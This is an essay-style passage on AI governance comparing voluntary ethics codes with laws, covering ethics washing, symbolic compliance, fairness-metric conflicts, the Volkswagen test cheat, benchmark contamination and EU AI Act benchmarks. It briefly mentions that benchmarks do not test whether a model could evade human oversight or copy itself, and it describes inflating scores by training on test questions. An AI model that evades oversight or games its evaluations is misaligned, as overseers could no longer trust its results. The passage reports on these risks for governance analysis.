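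It is also uncertain how much the pledge influenced these laws. In June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that already mentioned having independent experts examine such models. OpenAI had used outside testers on GPT-4 before that. The pledge and the laws may both have copied what some companies were already doing, in which case the voluntary practice influenced the laws more than the written promise did. The link between voluntary guidelines and law is clearer for the AI Act as a whole, since Floridi, who served on the Commission's expert group, credits the group with the Act's ethical framework.

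Marchant notes that even without legislation, courts can hold a company liable for damage that results from ignoring principles its industry has adopted, and insurers can refuse to cover a company that doesn't comply.

### Ethics washing

Critics think companies publish principles to put off laws. Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) was an early statement of this charge, now known as "ethics washing". One of Wagner's examples, quoted in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, comes from a 2018 conference panel. A member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the company receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

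The charge usually combines a claim about a company's motive with a claim about its conduct, and one can be true without the other. A company might publish principles to delay a law and still follow them, or publish them sincerely and fail to act on them. Outsiders can sometimes check the conduct, but they rarely have good evidence of the motive.

The European Commission's expert group provides unusually direct evidence of what companies wanted. According to Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, 23 of its 52 members came from companies and only four were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Bietti cites an account that company representatives later insisted the phrase not appear anywhere in the group's guidelines. Metzinger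 concluded that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", a line Haggstrom (2019) quotes with approval. But Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

The companies weakened the guidelines but had less success in blocking legislation. The AI Act now bans several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring.

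Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts most of the charge of ethics washing but rejects some critics' conclusion that ethics itself is a distraction. Bietti calls this view "ethics bashing". A company's ethics board may do no real ethical reasoning, so its failures can't discredit such reasoning. Anyone who says that the board is a façade, or that a company should not sell facial recognition to the police, is making a moral argument. Deciding what a law should forbid also takes moral argument, so law can't replace ethics.

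This reply defends moral reasoning but does little to strengthen the case for voluntary corporate guidelines. In the fuller version in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti argues that morality itself requires effective laws and strong external checks, and that ethics work inside companies mostly protects their existing business models. Bietti attributes IBM's 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, and gives IBM's internal ethics process no credit.

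### How to tell norms from penalties

Some of the best examples of successful guidelines involve a penalty other than legal enforcement. Marchant's favourite is stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who show that they followed the agreed standards, and a rejected paper is a serious loss. Marchant also says that carmakers may follow guidelines on self-driving vehicles to avoid formal regulation. These cases support voluntary guidelines, but they don't show that anyone complied because of the norm itself. Marchant concedes that AI companies are harder to persuade when a guideline would cut their profits, as a guideline against manipulating people might.

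Developers follow a norm when they do something because they think they should, or because their colleagues expect it, and would do it even if nobody could punish them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that ethics frameworks have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems. A company could provide better evidence by introducing a guideline in some teams a year before the others, without linking it to pay or promotion. If the early teams' hiring software treated applicants more fairly in tests that the developers didn't know about, the guideline would probably be the cause. Experiments that ask developers what they would do can show whether a code affects their intentions, but not whether it changes the software they build.

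Researchers could also look at what companies do when a legal threat disappears. After President Trump revoked the executive order in 2025, American companies no longer had to report their red-team results to the federal government. If a company kept testing just as thoroughly in a market where customers couldn't see the tests and no other law required them, that would be good evidence that norms influence behaviour. But the EU's testing duty took effect seven months later, so companies that sell in Europe had only a short period without a legal threat.

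## The case that codes, checklists and laws all produce paperwork

Sceptics who expect symbolic compliance with both codes and laws take most of their evidence from outside AI, especially from American employment law, where researchers can study decades of court decisions.

### Why organisations separate paper from work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out the theory behind this view in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many offices and procedures with little apparent connection to the work, and argued that these give an organisation legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, for example that it has a personnel department. An organisation that fits these beliefs can more easily attract money and defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not the department improves its output.

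Conforming also causes problems, because general rules suit particular jobs badly and structures borrowed from different places conflict with one another. An organisation that strictly enforced all its policies would work less efficiently, and one that openly checked whether it followed them would create a public record of its failures. So organisations keep their policies and let staff work around them, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". Managers leave decisions to professionals, set goals too vague to miss, and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

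Outsiders help to keep this going. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value because doing so is more stable than constant inspection.

Meyer and Rowan think that most people in decoupled organisations act in good faith, and that staff who are committed to the official picture also work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Everyone on an AI company's ethics board could therefore believe in the board even if it changed nothing. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

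Meyer and Rowan expect an organisation's success to depend on results where customers can easily judge its output, and more on appearances where output is hard to judge. This suggests that a rule requiring a measurable result is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a rule requiring a procedure. Meyer and Rowan also say that American schools once provided fairly specific training, which people judged strictly, but later provided loosely defined services, which people judged by certification. AI regulation could shift the same way, from testing products to certifying procedures.

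### What auditing adds

Inspection may not fix decoupling, even though an auditor can compare the policy with the work. Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubts in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits can deliver what people now expect of them. Auditors can rarely repeat the work, so they often examine the organisation's own system of controls instead. The organisation then arranges its work to leave records that auditors can read.

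According to Power, this can make the work worse. A team building hiring software might replace an afternoon of arguing about its training data with a signed form confirming that a review took place. The form is easier to audit, but the team might have found more faults by arguing.

### How a policy becomes proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied these ideas to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the Act made employment discrimination illegal without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant. Edelman (2016), in *Working law*, starts from the observation that virtually all American companies now have antidiscrimination policies, while women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman's explanation runs roughly as follows:

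1. A legislature passes a law whose central term is ambiguous.
2. Company lawyers and personnel managers decide what it requires, and treat the task mainly as avoiding lawsuits.
3. They create policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which other companies copy.
4. Employees take their complaints to these offices, so the company's own staff decide in practice what counts as discrimination.
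5. When an employee sues, the company cites its procedures in its defence, and people come to see the procedures as what the law demands.
6. Judges begin by mentioning the procedures, then treat them as relevant, and eventually accept their existence as evidence that nobody discriminated.

Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the companies that the law is meant to govern end up supplying its meaning.

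The last step is the easiest to test. Edelman, Krieger and three colleagues drew a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had treated an employer's policy, office or procedure as a sign of innocence without seriously examining whether it worked. *When organizations rule* (2011) reports that judges did this more often over time. They were most likely to do it when the employee had little power, and when the case depended on something a court can't observe, such as a manager's motive.

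Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study which side won. Judges accepted an average of 0.40 structures per opinion without real scrutiny and properly examined 0.42, or about half each. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges accepted structures without real scrutiny, even after the researchers allowed for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the year.

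This is a correlation, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the company's policy as extra support. But the effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They had less reason to look for an excuse to rule for the company, so they may have taken the policy as a sign of a well-run workplace.

*Leopold v. Baccarat*, which a New York federal court decided in 2000, just after the sample ends, shows how weak a policy a court can accept. An employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The employer pointed to its harassment policy, which told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she was accusing, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. She testified that she and several co-workers had been too afraid to use it, and pointed out that it fell short of the federal equality agency's guidelines.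 The court acknowledged the defect in the complaint route but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

The Supreme Court had encouraged this deference in 1998 by letting employers cite such procedures in their defence against harassment claims. But those rulings can't be the whole explanation. Krieger and colleagues note that judges deferred even more readily in cases of unequal treatment, where they had to infer the employer's intent.

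These studies measured what happened in court, not whether companies with policies discriminated less than companies without them. A policy that a judge accepted too easily might still have done some good in the workplace.

### Privacy law and the company's own word

In Edelman's account, the trouble starts with an undefined term, but more precise rules may not prevent it. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, finds a similar pattern in privacy law, where some duties are clear. The clear ones mostly concern process, such as keeping records or completing an assessment, and vendors sell software that produces the paperwork. Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that a project could go ahead because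 the privacy team had "checked the boxes".

Large fines don't necessarily help. The EU's data protection regulation allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Waldman accepts that this gets executives' attention. The regulation is meant to reduce risks to the people whose data a company holds. Privacy lawyers and managers told Waldman they understood this, but said companies' programmes often concentrated on risks to the company, such as lawsuits or bad publicity. A bigger fine may therefore lead a company to spend more on whatever would protect it in an investigation, which could be a safer product or more paperwork.

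Waldman's most telling case involves Google. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the company to run a privacy programme and have a qualified, independent assessor review it about every two years. The order was fairly specific, and the FTC could seek penalties for breaches. In the first review, the assessor found, in wording close to the order's, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. The evidence cited was Google's answers to the assessor's questions. The assessor also concluded that the company's privacy controls were working, based on Google's own description of them.

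Waldman read a redacted copy, so the full report may contain better evidence. But the FTC had asked for an "assessment", which can rest on statements by the company's managers. Much of the order's value depended on this choice, because an audit would have required the outsider to examine the evidence independently.

Waldman's few interviews can't show how common the problem is. Waldman also says that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers and that the problem is not yet as advanced in privacy law as in employment law. The host of TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* considers many privacy laws and company programmes "generally a good thing", but grants that the criticisms need an answer. Settling that disagreement would require comparing companies' data practices with what they would have been without the laws, which interviews about compliance can't do.

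### Evasion, cheap compliance and displaced effort

People who complain that a rule "only produces paperwork" may mean any of three failures. Suppose a law requires hiring software to explain its decisions to rejected applicants.

A company *evades* the law if it ignores the duty, or relabels its product as an "advisory tool" to escape the legal definition. *Cheap compliance* is formal compliance at the lowest possible cost. Marc Böhlen, who worked on the IEEE's AI ethics guidelines, gives an example in openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*. The draft guidelines suggested giving care robots a button that asks "why did you do that?". A robot could reply that it did what its makers programmed it to do, and its makers could then tick the box for transparency. Böhlen said they could tick it "in a cheap way or a deep way", and that the IEEE's scheme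 had no way to ensure quality.

*Displaced effort* can occur even in a company that takes the rule seriously. Its developers write long, honest documents in time they could have spent fixing the software. The product suffers if this leaves them less time for fixes than they had before the rule. For example, a team might have spent two weeks a year finding and fixing unfair results. If the law leads managers to allow ten weeks, and documents take six, the team has four weeks for the product, twice as many as before. If managers allow no extra time and the documents take one week, product work falls by half. The product loses out only in the second case, even though paperwork takes a larger share of the team's time in the first (60% against 50%).

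Heavier penalties and more inspections should reduce evasion but do little about minimal compliance, which breaks no rule. They may also divert more effort from product work, since nervous managers will want more records. The employer in *Leopold* had a policy and Google submitted its assessment, so both are examples of minimal compliance. Neither Edelman nor Waldman measured how much product work the documents displaced.

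### Fairness checklists

Checklists earned a good reputation in surgery and aviation, and several organisations have written them for AI. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied what people who build AI systems would want from a checklist. They worked with 48 practitioners from twelve technology companies, through interviews and workshops where participants helped revise a draft checklist on fairness.

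Participants described their companies' fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few committed individuals. They worried that a checklist would turn a difficult judgement into a procedure to get through, and that it would slow them down when managers wanted to ship. They asked for one that fitted their existing workflow and prompted discussion. Many also thought an official process would help, because the person who raised fairness would no longer be acting alone. The final version of the checklist covers a product from the first idea to changes after launch, and encourages teams to adapt the items to their own system.

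Letting each team rewrite the items makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a team dropped one because it was irrelevant or because it was awkward. Other practitioners have asked for less flexibility. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) turned Morley and colleagues' grid of ethics tools into an online guide and asked 40 companies working on self-driving vehicles to try it. They received nine responses, two of them incomplete. Respondents found the guide relatable but still too general, and wanted more precise instructions and examples. Nine volunteers are too few to represent the industry. The low response rate may be more informative than their answers, since an optional tool can't do much for companies that don't use it.

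The two studies show what practitioners like and fear, which helps in designing a checklist, but neither tested whether teams with the checklist or guide built fairer or safer systems.

### Checklists and impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, provides better evidence because it changed its rules for thousands of papers at once. It can also reject papers, so its requirements have more force than an ordinary guideline.

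In 2019 the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist, which asked authors whether they had reported details such as how they ran their experiments and how much their results varied. That year the conference also began to expect code to be released with accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. This changed what researchers released to the public, but the checklist can't account for all of the increase, because the code policy arrived in the same year and sharing code was already becoming more common. Only about a third of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them judge a paper.

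In 2020 NeurIPS also required each paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", including possible harms to society. The conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, and that those who foresaw no consequences could say so. A year later it dropped the separate statement and put a question about harms in its checklist. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. The collected statements can't show whether anyone abandoned a harmful project or chose a safer one.

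The two requirements differ in how easily others can check what authors submit, and Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that this matters. Anyone can check whether an author has released code, and other researchers can try to run it. But nobody can tell in the year of publication whether a forecast about society is right, so careless and thoughtful statements both meet the requirement.

A later experiment, at NeurIPS 2024, was meant to make the checklist harder to fill in carelessly. Authors could submit their papers to an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with the text. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), which covers 234 papers, reports that over 70% of surveyed authors found the assistant useful and 70% said they would revise their papers or answers. Some resubmitted papers contained substantive changes. These authors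 had volunteered, so they were probably more conscientious than most. The researchers also found that authors could get better marks from the assistant by making up justifications, without improving their papers.

### Model cards

A model card is a short fact sheet that describes what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people. An employer choosing hiring software could then see that a model worked worse for older applicants, even if its average score was good.

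Developers tend to leave out the parts of a model's documentation that matter most to a user who wants to avoid harm. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. This doesn't prove that they were hiding anything, because describing how you trained a model takes much less work than finding out where it fails.

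The cards have no standard layout, which makes omissions hard to spot. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined documentation for five frontier models, along with 100 cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. An outsider can quickly see a blank box on a standard form, but has to read a free-form document closely to notice what its writer left out.

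Liang and colleagues also ran a small trial in which they added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads rose moderately afterwards. If users prefer well-documented models, developers have a commercial reason to write good cards. But the models themselves didn't change, so the trial shows an effect on users' choices, not on design. Filling in a card could improve a model if it uncovered a fault that the developers then fixed, but the trial didn't test for this.

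### When documents gain force

Defenders of this paperwork reply that a document that changes nothing today may become useful once someone relies on it. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study hoped for this when they said a checklist could strengthen the position of people who already argued for fairness. This is fairly weak evidence, because the participants were only describing what they expected.

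The court cases provide firmer evidence. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman said her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex. The company answered that she was married to another employee and that it had a policy against nepotism. This time the court looked at how the company used the policy. The company had often not applied it to men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she filed her complaint. Promoting her wouldn't have broken its terms either. The policy helped her win because it gave the court a standard to compare with the company's conduct.

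Privacy policies have similarly gained legal force. Waldman notes that companies first published them voluntarily, partly to stave off regulation. Most of the FTC's privacy cases now accuse a company of breaking promises it made to consumers, often in a privacy policy. But the agency brings only about ten privacy cases a year, so most companies can expect that nobody will compare their conduct with their promises, and they can also protect themselves by promising less.

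The best evidence that paperwork can change results comes from a study of American employers by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), which Krieger and colleagues summarise. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minority staff did little for women and minorities, and may have harmed minority groups. Agreements with the federal office that oversees government contractors, however, raised the numbers of women and minorities in management. Those agreements were also documents, but they set numerical goals and timetables for hiring or promotion, and the office held employers to them. Because the goals and the supervision came together, we can't tell from this comparison whether either would have worked alone.

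## Whether an ethical aim survives being turned into a test

Rees and Müller want every set of AI principles to include something measurable. A good reason to agree is that developers can't meet a requirement for a measured result with paperwork alone. But inspectors can rarely measure fairness or understanding directly, so they measure a substitute, such as a selection rate or a reading score. Substitutes that are easier to check may have less to do with the original aim.

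### Rules and standards

Lawyers usually discuss this trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts. They leave a standard open, and a court or regulator settles its content later, when judging what somebody did. "Explain each decision in text at or below an eighth-grade reading level" is a rule, and "explain each decision clearly" is a standard. (Many technical standards, confusingly, are rules in this sense.)

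A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to research the answer in advance. But a standard usually costs more to use, because each company has to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to work through each case. Which is cheaper therefore depends largely on the number of similar cases. Suppose a rule costs €2 million to draft and a standard €200,000, but a case costs €1,000 to resolve under the rule and €10,000 under the standard. The rule saves €9,000 per case, so it recovers its extra €1.8 million drafting cost after 200 cases. If the technology changes so fast that the rule is useless after 150, the standard would have been cheaper. A rule is probably better for hiring software, because many employers use similar products. The most capable models come from a few companies and change every few months, so a standard suits them better.

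Kaplow also expects conduct to follow rules more closely than standards, because people can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. A developer can compute a reading score in a second but might need a lawyer to predict what a court would call clear. Edelman's work on employment law complicates this, because employers themselves supplied much of the standard's content.

A rule that fits its purpose badly may simply be too crude. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided, so lawmakers can keep a rule and add conditions and exceptions to it. The added detail makes the rule harder to write and to follow.

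### A reading score

The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which researchers developed for the US Navy in the 1970s, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Two testers who count the same way will get the same answer, so a legal limit at eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) would be fully checkable.

Suppose this limit applies to software that explains a medical scan to the patient, and the software writes: "The SHAP map is red. The kappa is high." SHAP is a technique for estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, and kappa is a measure of agreement between raters. The text has nine words, two sentences and ten syllables, so its grade is

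0.39 × 4.5 + 11.8 × 1.11 − 15.59 ≈ −0.7

By this measure a child too young for school could read it, yet it tells a patient nothing.

A good explanation can also fail the formula's test. "The software flagged your eye scan because it resembles scans from patients who later developed diabetes" has 16 words and 27 syllables, and scores 10.6. A company could comply by writing "The software flagged your eye scan. It looks like scans from people who later got diabetes." This version scores 3.8 and is slightly clearer, so the limit does some good when the writer wants patients to understand. But a reading-level requirement, like the one researchers used in an experiment with developers, can change the text without informing anyone better.

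Before any law exists, the score probably tracks clarity fairly well, because writers who care about their readers tend to choose short sentences and common words. Once a company writes to satisfy the formula, it can use them without caring about its readers. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. The usual statement of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a little too strong, because a text that scores 20 is still likely to be hard for a patient to read even after the law takes effect.

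### Fairness measures that conflict

With fairness, lawmakers have several reasonable measures to choose from, but they often can't require all of them at once.

Some American courts use software that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Suppose that half of the defendants in group A will reoffend and a fifth of those in group B. The software has the same precision for both groups, meaning that 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It also has the same detection rate, because it flags 80% of those who will reoffend. This sounds even-handed, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that fixes the false-positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend. If *p* is the share of the group who will reoffend, then

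false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. A person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B.

A law could require equal false-positive rates instead, but then something else has to differ:

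| What the law makes equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and detection (80%) | False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Detection (80%) and false-positive rate (20%) | Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Precision (80%) and false-positive rate (5%) | Detection | 20% | 80% |

In the second row, a judge should take the label much more seriously for one group than for the other. In the third, the software misses most of the people in group A who will reoffend.

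The same conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that its high-risk scores were equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Because 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, against 39% of the white defendants, a tool with equal precision had to produce unequal error rates. Those reoffending rates may themselves be biased, because researchers usually learn about reoffending from arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

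Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions are that a score of, for example, 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who will reoffend should get the same average score in both groups, and that people who won't should too. All three can hold only if the software predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

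The proof applies to human judges as well as software, so a vague duty to "be fair" leaves the conflict in place and lets whoever interprets the duty make the choice. By Edelman's account, that may be the company. This is a strong argument for a rule, since legislators would have to say openly which equality they want.

They would also have to choose a fairness test separately for different uses. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime. If the software in the example shortlisted job applicants, it would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio, which New York City uses in its audit law for hiring software, would be 0.4. An employer could defend the difference by pointing to the equal precision, and a rejected applicant could reply that past discrimination had produced the unequal base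 rates. A single fairness test for every kind of AI would settle some of these disputes badly.

### The Volkswagen emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a precise limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. In the laboratory test, a car sits on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that ran the full pollution controls only when it recognised these conditions. On the road, its American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

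The company put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015, and the affair cost it more than €30 billion.

The emissions limit was checkable and enforceable, and the possible penalties were huge, but for years Volkswagen evidently expected to escape them. The authorities were measuring the wrong thing, so more frequent laboratory tests would have left the chance of detection, the factor in the earlier deterrence example, close to zero.

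Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to cheat. AI companies can prepare for a known test much more easily, by training a model on the questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4 that the model's training had included data from two mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models). OpenAI did this to improve the model's reasoning. A company could also inflate its scores by accident, if a benchmark's questions appeared on web pages it had collected for training.

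### Making a test harder to game

One answer from supporters of checkable rules is that an authority could add a second test that works where the first one fails. For medical explanations, it could ask ordinary readers what the text means, and "the SHAP map is red" would fail. Asking readers costs more than counting syllables, and two groups of readers might disagree. Adding tests also produces more false alarms. If a fair system has a 5% chance of failing each of eight independent tests, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction makes each test less likely to catch a real fault.

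Making tests unpredictable also helps. In 2017 the EU began to require road tests for new car models, in traffic and weather that engineers can't predict exactly. An AI authority could similarly keep its test questions secret and replace them after use. But companies would then find it harder to check their products in advance or to challenge a result, which gives up part of the advantage Kaplow sees in rules.

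Authorities can also monitor outcomes, such as whether patients act on the explanations they receive. This comes closest to measuring what the rule is meant to achieve, but the results come only after any harm has occurred and depend on doctors and patients as well as the software.

I think the most promising answer is to put a checkable minimum underneath a broader duty.

American car emissions rules already worked this way. They set a limit that cars had to meet in the laboratory and also banned devices that weaken pollution controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen broke the law even though its cars passed the test. The broader duty is a standard and has the usual drawbacks of one. Courts may also come to treat meeting the minimum as sufficient, much as American judges did with employers' harassment policies.

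### The EU AI Act as a set of benchmarks

The EU's AI Act contains many standards in Kaplow's sense. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must have "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, and their makers must examine training data for "possible biases". Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to turn the Act's duties into tests for large language models and ran them on twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo.

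Some duties came through almost intact. The Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. None of the models had a built-in watermark, so all of them scored zero. Other duties changed considerably:

- **Interpretability.** The Act requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. The benchmark measures calibration, which is whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model could still give a rejected applicant no idea why it rejected them.
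- **Disclosure.** The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The benchmark puts 74 yes-or-no questions to the model and counts how often it denies being human. This doesn't cover a user who never thinks to ask.
- **Privacy.** Without the companies' training data, the testers could only check whether models had memorised personal details from a public dataset. The test detected nothing, so every model got full marks.
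- **Explainability.** Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate test and left it out.

INSAIT, one of the institutes behind the project, saw the difficulties with privacy and copyright as a sign that the regulation might need refining so that tests could be reliable. Refining it could usefully clarify the law, but could also narrow a legal duty to fit the available benchmark.

Averaging the scores is also a problem because it lets a strong result offset a weak one. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.84 was the mean of five scores, which ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 1.00 for privacy and data governance. The perfect score came from tests that detect very little, but it still offset the weak one for fairness. A company accused of discrimination could hardly offer good data protection as a defence. Guldimann and colleagues stress that their scores have no legal standing, and that nobody can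 use them to decide whether a model complies until concrete standards exist.

Two years later the tests still had large gaps. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard on COMPL-AI for staff at the French bank BNP Paribas who review models before deployment. Benchmarks covered twelve of the framework's eighteen technical requirements, and the dashboard left explainability for human reviewers to assess. For environmental impact, it measured the energy each test run consumed. This figure was accurate but left out the energy used to train the model, which the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document.

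The bank's experience also shows that a score can be based on very little evidence. One model got 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and a reviewer who asked why learned that the score came from ten answers. If each answer was marked either right or wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The dashboard makes such details easier to find, but its headline gauge combines only security, toxicity, privacy and robustness, so a model could discriminate badly without lowering it.

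Prandi and colleagues looked for gaps in six public benchmarks by using a language model to sort their 194,955 questions by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. A company could therefore report excellent scores on popular benchmarks that don't measure some of the dangers that most worried the code's drafters. But question-and-answer benchmarks are an unlikely place to find such tests, and companies may run others privately, so the result doesn't show that nobody can test for these risks.

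In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) took a different approach to the Act's vague words. They wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically as developers update a system, and required the company to declare and justify every threshold. For robustness against attacks, the required pass rate is the higher of a minimum for the field and the rate the company claimed in its documentation minus a declared tolerance. If the minimum is 80%, the claim 95% and the tolerance 5 points, the system must reach 90%. With the same tolerance, a company that claimed 82% would need 80%. Companies can therefore lower their own target by claiming less, so the check depends mainly on the minimum to keep the target high enough.

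Their bias check asks the system the same question on behalf of people of different ages, incomes, nationalities or genders, and compares eight features of the answers. One is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which is more useful for this comparison than as a target because it could reveal that a system talks down to some customers. The system passes if no feature differs statistically significantly between groups. But small samples rarely produce significant differences, so a company could improve its chances of passing by asking fewer questions unless the rule sets a minimum number.

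The checks were best at detecting changes after release. A financial advice chatbot's developers rebuilt its collection of reference documents every week without reassessing it, and the chatbot's rate of false statements rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over three rebuilds. An automatic comparison of the old and new collections detected the first rebuild. The checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit of the chatbot, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and they warn that a pass shows only that a system meets the criteria somebody chose to encode.

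Companies have some extra time to choose better criteria. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take full effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed many of them to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

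## Experiments with developers: codes, guidance and enforcement

Governments will not randomly assign companies to a law or a guideline, but a few researchers have run similar experiments with individual developers. They gave randomly chosen groups different texts or incentives and compared what each group decided or built. Many participants were students, and none risked a job or a fine. Still, the experiments test assumptions that both sides make about developers, such as that they will act on a code they have read or that more detailed rules would improve their work.

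### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes developers' ethical decisions. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

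Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

The researchers first interviewed people about ethical decisions they had made at work, but concluded that developers might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. They therefore based most of the situations on questions programmers had posted online, and took the others from an older study of business students. They preferred situations that had divided people in a pilot, because developers don't need a code to make an obvious choice. In one, a developer can either copy company data onto a personal hard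 drive to work at home or stay late at the office. In another, which resembles the Volkswagen case, the developer must decide whether to write software that evades a test.

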